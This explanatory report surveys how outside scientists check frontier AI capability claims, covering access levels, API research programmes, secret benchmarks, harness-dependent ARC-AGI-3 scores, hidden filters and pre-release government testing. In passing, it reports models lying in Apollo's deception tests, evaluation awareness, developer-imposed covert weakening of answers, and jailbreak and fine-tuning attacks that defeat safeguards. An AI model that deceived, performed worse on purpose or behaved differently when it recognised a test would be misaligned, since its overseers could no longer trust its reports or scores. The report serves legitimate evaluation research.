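# How outside scientists can verify frontier AI capability claims: API access, secure enclaves, weight escrow, embedded evaluators and audits

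## Capability claims and the access needed to check them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build and test these models, then make capability claims based on the results. They may claim that a new model can do advanced mathematics, that it cannot give serious help to someone building a weapon, or that its filters stop people who try to misuse it. Governments, customers and other scientists rely on these claims but mostly cannot check them without the company's help.

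Anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can run the model and alter it, which includes training away its refusals. Some developers publish their weights. Others keep them on their own servers, partly because a rival with a copy would get an expensive product for free, and partly because nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies are circulating. Outsiders then reach the model through a chat window or an API (an interface that lets other software send the model inputs and receive its outputs). They do not see the training data, the company's internal test results or its unreleased models.

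The company making a capability claim has the strongest interest in it and also holds most of the evidence for it. Companies do invite outside evaluators in, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, little technical information (much of it unverifiable) and only days for work that could use weeks.

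How much access would be enough? That depends on the claim.

### What it would take to settle a claim

The easiest claims to check are those published with an output that outsiders can examine. If a company announces that its model has proved a theorem and publishes the proof in a form a computer can verify, any competent person can check the proof without access to the model.

To check a test score, outsiders need to know how the developer ran the test. They can rerun a public test on a public model, but their score depends on the exact model version, the prompts, the tools available to the model, the sampling settings and the number of attempts. A developer can also run a test many times and report the best run. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders need to know whether the developer tested a specially trained variant, and need continuing access to the same version after newer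 ones replace it. Otherwise, a failure to reproduce the score proves very little, because the tester may have had a different model.

A single clear success disproves the claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, but even many failures don't fully prove it, because a model can fail for reasons other than inability, such as a refusal or a poor prompt.

Claims about safeguards concern the whole system around the model: refusal training, input and output filters, and account monitoring. To test them, an outsider has to attack the system with its protections on and also see what the model does with them off. Some developers report only the results with safeguards applied, as Charnock and colleagues note, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the filters. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further, giving government testers at the UK AI Security Institute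 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation several versions of their safeguards, along with details such as known vulnerabilities and the scores their filters assigned.

Claims about unreleased models and about what happens inside the company are the hardest for outsiders to check. There is no public interface to query, and the evidence consists of logs, internal reports and the memories of staff. An outsider may get only a summary. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. This was more useful than no statement, but METR could not verify it.

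### The Riemann proof: a verified theorem and an unverified collaboration

A single announcement can contain very different kinds of claims. On 20 November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) cites a BBC report that Alpöge used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude. The proof came without a conventional paper, as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument against fixed logical rules.

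Outsiders checked the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified four things in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which already existed in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that the proved theorem was exactly the Mathlib statement, not a subtly easier one. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, had accepted the result.

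The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that an independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. Rubinstein also published the scripts, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check.

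For the theorem, this is about as good as verification gets. Nobody needed Anthropic's permission, and nobody had to trust Alpöge.

The Lean files support the claim that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't show that Claude can prove it, because they contain no record of who had which idea. The communities' joint statement certifies the proof and does not mention Claude. The public account of the division of labour is Alpöge's own note, which *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) summarises. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November, and admits to not yet having mastered large parts of the argument.

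Other descriptions give more weight to expert guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a comparison from Quanta Magazine between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and a set of 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The accounts differ on whether the work took six weeks or months, and on whether Claude found the decisive idea itself or an expert steered it until it did. They may well be compatible, since the six-week timeline could cover only the final push, but an outsider can't settle these questions by recompiling the proof.

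In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an earlier result, in which an unreleased research version of Claude raised the proven lower bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. That result also came with a formally verifiable proof, but the humans had done little more than encourage the model, as Howlett reported from Anthropic's post in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. Both proofs can be checked by machine, but the accounts of human help, which differ considerably, come from Anthropic or its employee.

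The proof narrows down how it could have been produced. No person typed 17 million lines of Lean by hand, and an author who cannot yet explain much of the argument probably did not supply all of it. The proof is strong evidence that an expert working with Claude can produce such a result. To learn what Claude would do alone or with a weaker partner, an outsider would want the complete transcripts, the failed attempts, the exact version of the model and a chance to run it again from the same starting point. For an unreleased model, only Anthropic can provide these.

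The Clay Mathematics Institute faces a similar split, according to its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). The institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, accepts that the proof has passed formal verification. Its rules also cover who gets credit and the broad acceptance that comes from human understanding, and as of early December it had not decided what to do about the prize.

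A smaller problem is that a check covers only the object checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof published with it. Even a valid Lean proof would therefore not show whether the written proof is correct.

### False negatives, false positives and elicitation

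Most claims that matter for safety do not come with anything like a Lean file, so outsiders have to test the model. Testers can miss a dangerous capability (a false negative). They can also overestimate a capability (a false positive), for instance because a faulty test counted bad answers as good ones.

False negatives are the bigger worry for any claim that a model cannot do something. The main defence is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to get the best performance a model can give. A model that fails at a hacking task in one attempt may succeed when it has a code editor, a better prompt and fifty tries. Testers also ask for a helpful-only model, a version never trained to refuse dangerous requests, because they may not be able to tell whether an ordinary version is refusing a task or is unable to do it.

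Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a one in five chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. The testers are decent but rushed, and would find the ability 60% of the time if it were there. They find nothing. Assuming they never raise a false alarm, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is:

P(ability | nothing found) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 9%

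If the evaluators had enough time and good enough tools to find the ability 95% of the time when it exists, and they still found nothing, the chance that the model has it would be about 1%. The published report could read "we found no evidence of this capability" in both cases, but the more thorough test would give much stronger evidence that the ability is absent.

A reader can only tell them apart by knowing what access the testers had. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) therefore conclude in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors have to disclose their access and methods, because otherwise nobody can properly interpret their results.

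Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises the test, more tests of the same sort will not show how it behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested.

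### Access to the model, and to what surrounds it

With black-box access, a tester sends inputs to a model and sees only its outputs. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, or its unedited reasoning. White-box access lets the tester fully inspect the model's internals: the weights, the activations (the values that pass through the network as it processes an input) and the gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would affect the result).

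The boundaries between levels of access are not quite settled. Charnock and colleagues count unedited reasoning, helpful-only models and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) as black-box access. A black-box tester in their sense can therefore see a good deal more than a paying customer does.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works whatever the system looks like inside, and relies on repeated queries, which are easy to run. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That claim seems too strong for frontier models. A model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may change a model considerably between the external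 test and the release.

The more modest claim, that an audit without even black-box access is hardly an audit, holds up well. It is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access is necessary but far from sufficient. Testers who can only send prompts cover a tiny part of the possible inputs. With white-box access, they can mount stronger attacks, retrain the model to see what behaviours emerge, and look for internal signs of a behaviour that never appears in the outputs. Experiments on models with public weights support this view.

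Casper and colleagues use a separate term, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how a developer built and deployed a model: its methods, code, documentation, data, deployment details and internal test results. A tester can have all the weights and still lack this information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that auditors with white-box access typically do not get the training data. Without that data, they will find it hard to tell whether a model solved a test problem or remembered it. For claims about internal use, records matter more than the model, because logs might show how often a company's engineers accepted the model's code and the weights will not.

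### Structured access and the three access levels

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named a middle course between handing over a model and refusing all access, in which the developer lets people use the model but keeps control of it. The paper was about deploying models safely to users. The aim was to let people use a model's safe capabilities while keeping dangerous ones from spreading. A cloud service suited this better than software on the user's own machine because the developer could restrict what people did and stop them from modifying the system.

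*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, 2023) applies the idea to outside researchers. It examines what access different kinds of safety research need and proposes that developers offer "minimally sufficient access", the least that a given piece of research requires. This principle limits what can leak, but it also requires developers to provide enough access to answer the research question.

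Whether access is sufficient depends on its purpose. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to give developers and testers a common vocabulary for describing access along three dimensions. Model access runs from black-box to white-box. Model information covers training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety measures, each in minimal, substantial or comprehensive detail. The evaluation time frame is the number of working days a tester gets. They combine the three dimensions into Access Levels 1 to 3, where each level includes everything in the level below.

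| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; unedited reasoning; filters on or off | Further training on the tester's own data; control of sampling; output probabilities; filter responses | Activations, gradients and raw output scores; further training towards any goal the tester specifies; direct access to the filters |
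| Training data | Excluded sources; topics with both harmless and dangerous uses; areas covered by safety training | Nothing | Detailed contents of the datasets; how the developer selected them |
| Deployment | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions); the model's tools and permissions | Tool configurations; settings used when the model runs | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
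| Internal evaluations | Brief assertions about results, including conflicting ones | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safety measures | List of measures; design and performance of filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules for employee access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step-changes or when the release decision depends on the result. They also match the levels to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In their reading, AL1 is the minimum under the Code, AL2 is the current state of the art, and AL3 goes beyond it. They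 acknowledge that the Code can be read differently and that they could only work from what companies had made public.

The scheme is a bit inconsistent. The summary of AL1 refers to "minimal information", yet testers at that level get fairly substantial detail about safety measures. The text also describes AL1 testers as short of time, but the table for that level lists a minimum of 20 business days, the same as for AL2.

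Even the lowest level was well above what some testers were getting. Outside evaluators, for example, had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the other end, Charnock and colleagues knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed frontier model. They consider AL2 clearly within reach because they think its remaining security risks can be managed with existing tools and contracts.

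More access brings more risk. Someone who analyses enough output probabilities can work out a model's size and architecture, and a malicious tester could ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. White-box access makes reverse engineering even easier. However, a developer can let testers run white-box methods through an API or on the developer's premises without giving them a copy of the weights.

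Strength in one dimension can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, output probabilities let a tester with little time get a more precise estimate from fewer samples. But a tester limited to prompts will struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), even with the complete training data. And a tester with only a week to read a thousand pages of documentation can't make full use of it.

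The access levels describe what testers receive. Auditors use separate assurance levels to grade how confident anyone should be in the testers' conclusions. Charnock and colleagues designed the access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, so they best suit claims that a model cannot do something or that its safeguards hold. Many test scores can be checked with less than AL1 access, provided the developer discloses its methods. Even AL3 access would not show how much Alpöge helped Claude, because it includes full evaluation transcripts but not records of a company's own staff working with the model.

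## Researcher access through an API

Most outside scientists have less access than the lowest of these levels provides. They send prompts through the same API as paying customers, to the same released models, with the same filters on. Developers can provide this access at little expense, and it exposes almost nothing that customers couldn't already see. It is often enough to confirm that a released model has a capability but rarely enough to rule one out.

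### From application to publication

Research programmes usually subsidise researchers' use of an API without letting them see more than other customers can. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program is typical. Applicants apply through a third-party service and describe their research question and how they plan to use OpenAI's products, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*. The company wants work on responsible deployment, risks and social effects, and says it especially wants to subsidise researchers with limited money and institutional support. Applicants need a current affiliation with a university or other research organisation, though nonprofits that do research can also apply. Successful applicants receive up to $1,000 in API credits, which last 12 months and work on any of the company's public models, according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

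The vetting and publication steps are less clear. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI helped applicants get access, and warned that those without connections might never hear back. Researchers also disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing, and whether to publish the prompts that had broken its model. These observations came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they show that the complaints existed in 2024, but not how common the problems were.

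GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, costs about $4 per task on one widely used set of tests, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). At that price, $1,000 in credits would buy about 250 attempts, which is enough for a careful study of a narrow question but not for a large benchmark.

OpenAI's newer programme is far bigger, but it is designed to help academics do science and mathematics with AI, not to test OpenAI's claims. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company announced free access to its advanced models through 2027 for 100,000 academics, each of whom can invite four collaborators from the same institution. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes the programme as centred on model access, training and hands-on support.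 Some participants will no doubt notice where the models fail, and a specialist's report of a failure in their own field can be very useful.

To test a model on dangerous topics, researchers need the developer's permission more than money for API credits. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the independent testing company Vals AI found the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic kept the less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, for organisations in a vetted programme called Glasswing, which had about 200 members according to *AI Waves 13*.

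| Programme | Who can take part | What they get | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at universities and other research organisations; research nonprofits | Up to $1,000 in API credits for 12 months, on public models | Studying deployment, risks and social effects |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers (OpenAI) | 100,000 selected academics, with up to four collaborators each | Free use of advanced models through 2027 | Doing science with AI |
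| Glasswing (Anthropic) | About 200 vetted organisations in mid-2026 | Claude Mythos 5, which the public could not use | Finding and fixing security flaws |

Only Glasswing loosens the restrictions, and a scientist outside its member organisations could not independently test Mythos 5. Even members may not have a helpful-only model, since a vetted version can still refuse some requests.

### What a run of failures can show

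Suppose a researcher gives a model the same task 100 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

If the true success rate were above about 3%, a run of 100 failures would happen less than one time in twenty. After 300 failures, this upper bound falls to about 1%. When every attempt fails, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it quickly gets expensive. Reaching 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts. The 250 attempts from the earlier example would give a bound of about 1.2% for a single task.

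A 1% success rate can still matter a great deal, because someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If they can easily tell a working answer from a broken one, the failed attempts waste only time and money.

The bigger limitation is that the bound covers only the prompt, tools and model version that the researcher used. Another prompt could still work half the time. A researcher with 300 attempts may therefore learn more from trying 30 approaches ten times each than from trying one approach 300 times, although the bound for each approach will be much looser (about 26%).

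The attempts also have to be independent. If the sampling settings make the model give nearly the same answer every time, the researcher learns hardly more from 100 attempts than from one. If the developer replaces the model halfway through, which an outsider may never find out, the researcher has only 50 failures from each of two models, and the bound for each is about 6%.

### Testing on secret questions

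A high score on a public test can also be unreliable because the model may have seen the questions, or even the answers, during training. One remedy is for an outside organisation to write the questions, keep them secret and run the test itself.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs ARC-AGI, a series of tests built around unfamiliar visual puzzles. It publishes some tasks for practice and keeps others secret. To test a closed model, though, it has to send secret tasks to the developer's servers. It therefore calls these tasks "semi-private" and requires the developer to agree not to keep any of the data. It reserves a more tightly guarded set for its own competition.

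The foundation can't inspect a company's servers to confirm that it has deleted the data, and it acknowledges that some questions may leak over time. Besides the contracts, its main defences are to release a new version of the test about once a year and to watch the gap between scores on the public and semi-private tasks, since a change in that gap can be a sign of leakage. These precautions are sensible, but they are probably better at detecting large leaks than small ones.

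Outsiders can check much of the rest because ARC Prize publishes its testing code and, for ARC-AGI-3, replays of what the model did in each task. Some AI companies donate to the foundation, which could create a conflict of interest, but its policy gives donors no access to the secret tasks and no power to delay results. When ARC Prize tests a model before release, it publishes the results within 30 days of the release. An academic panel reviews the policy but not individual results.

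This kind of testing only works if the developer accepts the tester's terms. Anthropic required all Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because that would have given Anthropic the secret questions. Anthropic may have had good safety reasons to keep records, such as investigating misuse, but the rule prevented an independent check of its model. Presumably they later reached an arrangement, because ARC Prize has since published a score for the newer Claude Fable 5.2.

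### The two scores of GPT-6.2 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in a series of small interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal. The model has to work these out by exploring, then act on what it learns. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that the same model scored 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard setup.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" harness instead uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the private reasoning from earlier moves and compresses long histories to make room for new moves.

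This split followed a dispute about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% on the official harness. That harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI argued that it trains its models to keep their reasoning, and that ChatGPT works this way too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup allowed fair comparisons between companies. Both arguments had merit, and when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize published results for both harnesses.

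In the September tests, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard harness. Strangely, its score there was twice as high with no reasoning effort (35.2%) as with low effort (17.5%). ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so an outsider can't easily tell whether this is a quirk of the model or noise. For the same reason, the gap between 99.9% and 100% is weak evidence of a real difference.

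ARC Prize's policy caps each run on the semi-private tasks at $10,000, but the listed costs for GPT-6 Astra range from about $17,000 to nearly $50,000. Either the cap had changed or ARC Prize did not apply it here. A standard $1,000 research grant would pay for about 6% of the cheapest run, so very few academics could repeat the test even if they had the questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", but that sentence doesn't mention the harness used to get the score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the same model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's own software. The criticism of the 99.9% figure is fair, but the article's title goes too far. The harness gave the model a better memory of its own work, but the model still had to find the rules of the games and the solutions itself.

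Which score should count depends on the claim. If OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve these games when used as OpenAI designed it to be used, the right number is 100%. The standard score is better for comparing it with a rival under equal conditions, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads on that score with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has an even bigger gap than Astra, with 97.5% on its adapter and 49.8% on the standard harness. Because the harness can change the score this much, a claim that names only a model and a percentage is incomplete.

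For claims that a model *cannot* do something, the higher score matters more. A tester who saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% might have concluded that the model could barely play these games, even though two memory settings tripled its results. Good elicitation therefore depends on knowing which settings the developer uses.

### Changing models and hidden filters

A developer can update a model, alter its standing instructions or adjust the filters around it while keeping the same model name in the API. Any of these changes can make an earlier result impossible to reproduce.

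Researchers can do a little to guard against changes to the model during a study. They can use a dated version where the developer offers one, record when they ran each test, and repeat a small set of control questions at the start and end of the study. If the control scores shift by more than chance would explain, something has probably changed, but the researcher still won't know what. Developers could help by preserving old versions or by supplying proof of which model produced each answer.

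The problem of testers grading the wrong model was unusually visible with Fable 5. When its filters flagged a prompt, Anthropic's own apps sent it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had graded. The API refused flagged prompts outright unless the tester had chosen to have them retried on Opus.

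Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such switch. That may describe ordinary use well, but it is much less reassuring for testers, because the filters were concentrated on the topics where dangerous capabilities would show up.

Vals AI's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, show how badly refusals can distort a score. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the combined score was 93.18%, which ranked second. The score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place, when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures. If Fable 5 was about 93% accurate on the questions it answered, the filters must have blocked around 40% of the test.

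Neither number measures Fable 5's knowledge of science. The first includes another model's work, and the second counts every blocked question as one the model couldn't answer. Its real score on the full test was at least 55.56% and could have been well above 90%. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so a reader who looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

Other testers tried to separate the two models. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. This comparison is cleaner, but it applies only to the kinds of task that got past the filters. It can't be extended to science, because the filters caught science questions in particular.

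Testing Fable 5 with its filters off would measure the model's own capabilities, while testing it with them on measures what the public can get from it. DeepLearning.AI therefore seems too pessimistic when it concludes that the filters made it impossible to measure capabilities directly, and that a test without them would not settle the matter either because the public can't use that version. In June, outsiders could run only tests with the filters on, and Anthropic could retune those filters at any time.

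Anthropic had also added a restriction that, unlike those filters, left no trace. Willison (2026), who writes a blog about AI and software, quoted a passage about it from the model's 319-page system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and safety). According to the passage, Anthropic had limited Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as help with building training infrastructure. The user got a worse answer without notice, rather than a refusal or a switch to Opus.

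Anthropic's stated reasons were that recent models could speed up AI development and that using Claude to build competing models already broke its terms of service. Perhaps the best argument for secrecy is that a visible refusal would have shown a determined rival exactly which requests to rephrase. But *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

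The objection is strong for anyone trying to verify a capability claim, because a tester can count refusals and report them separately but can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from a genuine failure. The system card disclosed the policy in general terms, so a careful reader would have known that some answers might be affected, but not which ones. The tester could compare the model's results on AI development with its results on similar engineering tasks, but worse results on AI development might reflect a real weakness. The restriction also covered one of the subjects that outsiders most need to test, since a model that is good at building AI could speed up the whole field.

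Anthropic quickly backed down, telling WIRED "We made the wrong tradeoff" and that it would make the restriction visible. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. The change solved the worst part of the measurement problem by letting testers see when the restriction applied, though not what the model would have done without it.

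### Account bans and the safe harbour proposal

Some of the most useful tests involve behaviour that a developer's terms of service forbid. To test whether a model's safeguards work, a researcher has to try to get around them, which can look just like misuse to the company. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of leading AI companies prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. They pointed to researchers who had lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

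A ban can disrupt more than one study, because the researcher may need the same account for other work. Longpre and colleagues also described subtler effects on researchers, some of whom waited to see what happened to others before starting, chose milder problems to study, or shared their findings only with close contacts. If that is common, the public record will make models look safer than they are, because the most worrying results are the most likely to stay private.

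Their fear of lawsuits had precedents in other fields. Social media companies had sent cease-and-desist letters to people who studied their platforms, and computer security researchers had faced legal threats for decades. In 2022 the US Department of Justice advised prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that guidance was written for research on security flaws, and many AI tests look for other problems, such as bias or harmful advice.

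In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily adopt two protections for researchers. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows the company's published rules for reporting flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect researchers from losing their accounts over such work.

A malicious user could claim to be a researcher. The proposal offers two ways to deal with this. A company could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts to protect from suspension, so that it would not have to judge every applicant itself. Or it could keep its normal enforcement and give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Appeals are easier to set up, but a researcher could lose weeks of work while waiting for an answer. If outside institutions check applicants carefully, letting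 them choose is better for independence, because the company then can't quietly favour researchers who share its views.

Even under a generous safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue does not bind prosecutors or other companies, and the company can withdraw a voluntary promise. The safe harbour would mainly let researchers attack the public version of the model without fear of punishment. It would not necessarily give them a version without refusals or filters.

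The programmes of 2026 meet only some of these needs. OpenAI's credits lower the cost of research but don't protect researchers from bans or lawsuits. Visible refusals in Fable 5's API help with another complaint from the 2024 paper, that researchers often couldn't tell whether a filter had blocked a request or the model had declined it. Glasswing lets vetted organisations use a model that the public can't, but Anthropic runs it, whereas under the 2024 proposal a university could have vouched for a researcher whose findings Anthropic might not welcome.

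## Deeper access to models before release

A few organisations test models before release, sometimes with the refusals removed and the private reasoning visible. The main government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Specialist testers include METR, which measures how much work a model can do on its own, Apollo Research, which looks for deception, and SecureBio, which tests for dangerous knowledge of biology. The developer mostly decides what all these testers see and for how long.

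### What the extra access is for

| What testers receive | Error it reduces | Claim it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoints | Finding a danger only after staff have used the model for weeks | The model is safe to use inside the company |
| Helpful-only version | Mistaking a refusal for inability | The model cannot do something dangerous |
| Output probabilities | Missing a rare answer in a small sample | The model almost never gives a certain answer |
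| Unedited reasoning | Mistaking cheating for skill, or deliberate failure for inability | A score reflects what the model can do |
| Fine-tuning (further training on the tester's data) | Overlooking abilities that a little training would bring out | A capability is absent, even in a dormant form |
| Internal activations | Trusting good behaviour that depends on the model recognising a test | The model behaves the same way outside tests |

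SecureBio's work on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows why testers ask for a helpful-only version. The ordinary version refused every prompt in SecureBio's long biology tasks and its agentic ones. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the helpful-only version attempted the tasks and did about as well as the helpful-only version of o3, an earlier model. SecureBio could therefore say that the two models were about equally capable in this area.

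But a helpful-only version can also score too low. On short tests that rarely triggered refusals, the ordinary GPT-5 often did better. On questions about human pathogens, for example, it scored 53.7% and the helpful-only version scored 42.9%. The two versions came from different dates in July, and training away the refusals may have reduced the model's skill. The safest practice is probably to run both versions and take the higher score.

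Apollo Research found a much larger gap when it tested honesty. It gave GPT-5 a goal, such as keeping an aircraft in service, and a chance to report a false value that would help achieve it. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that the ordinary version lied in 3% of runs, or 21% when the instructions stressed the goal. The helpful-only version lied in 93% and 99%, respectively. These figures suggest that GPT-5's honesty in this test came largely from the training that the helpful-only version lacks, which matters if someone could remove that training. They don't predict how often the released model lies.

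Output probabilities let testers measure how likely a rare answer is. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only collect answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A tester with output probabilities can feed the model that answer and, in a single pass, calculate the chance of that exact answer by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each successive piece of text. The calculation covers only one wording, though, and if the model reasons before it answers, the result will depend on that reasoning.

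### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box access is not enough. Testers who can only send prompts tend to try the inputs they can think of. With gradients, they can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards failure, and the prompts that work best sometimes look like gibberish that no person would type. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working on open models, where they had the gradients, and then trying the attacks on the closed ones.

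Looking inside a model can also provide evidence that a behaviour is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. A tester with only black-box access can compare the model's answers to conservatives and liberals, but those examples may not be typical. White-box access lets the tester check whether a classifier can detect the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. Testers who can't fine-tune a model may also miss what a thief could do with it. Researchers have undone a model's safety training almost completely by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples.

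Google took the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave "input/output auditing" as an example. This is reasonable for many performance claims, since nobody needs the weights to check a score on ARC-AGI-3, but it is much less convincing for claims that a model can't do something or wouldn't misbehave. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues more carefully that black-box access carries fewer risks, so the question is when auditors need stronger access.

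Evidence from 2025 and 2026 strongly supports Casper and colleagues' claim that ordinary queries are not enough. It supports their case for full white-box access less directly, because hardly any outsiders have had it for a closed frontier model. Most of the known gains from deeper access have come from helpful-only versions, unedited reasoning and information about the system, which a developer can provide without exposing the weights.

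### Government testing

The tests of GPT-5's safeguards illustrate what information about a system can add. OpenAI hired 19 people with biology PhDs to attack the model through the API. In about 380 hours, they reported 46 possible ways around its protections. Three of these produced information that OpenAI considered practically useful to an attacker, and OpenAI said a filter would have blocked those three. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 80 hours on similar work and found partial weaknesses, but no attack that beat every layer and still produced good answers.

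AISI had access to prototype safeguards and to non-public details, including the monitoring system's design and the reasoning of the models that monitored for misuse. It found several ways to get past the model's own refusals and one attack that got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI was fixing that weakness when it published the results, and said that anyone developing the attack would in practice have triggered enough warnings to get banned.

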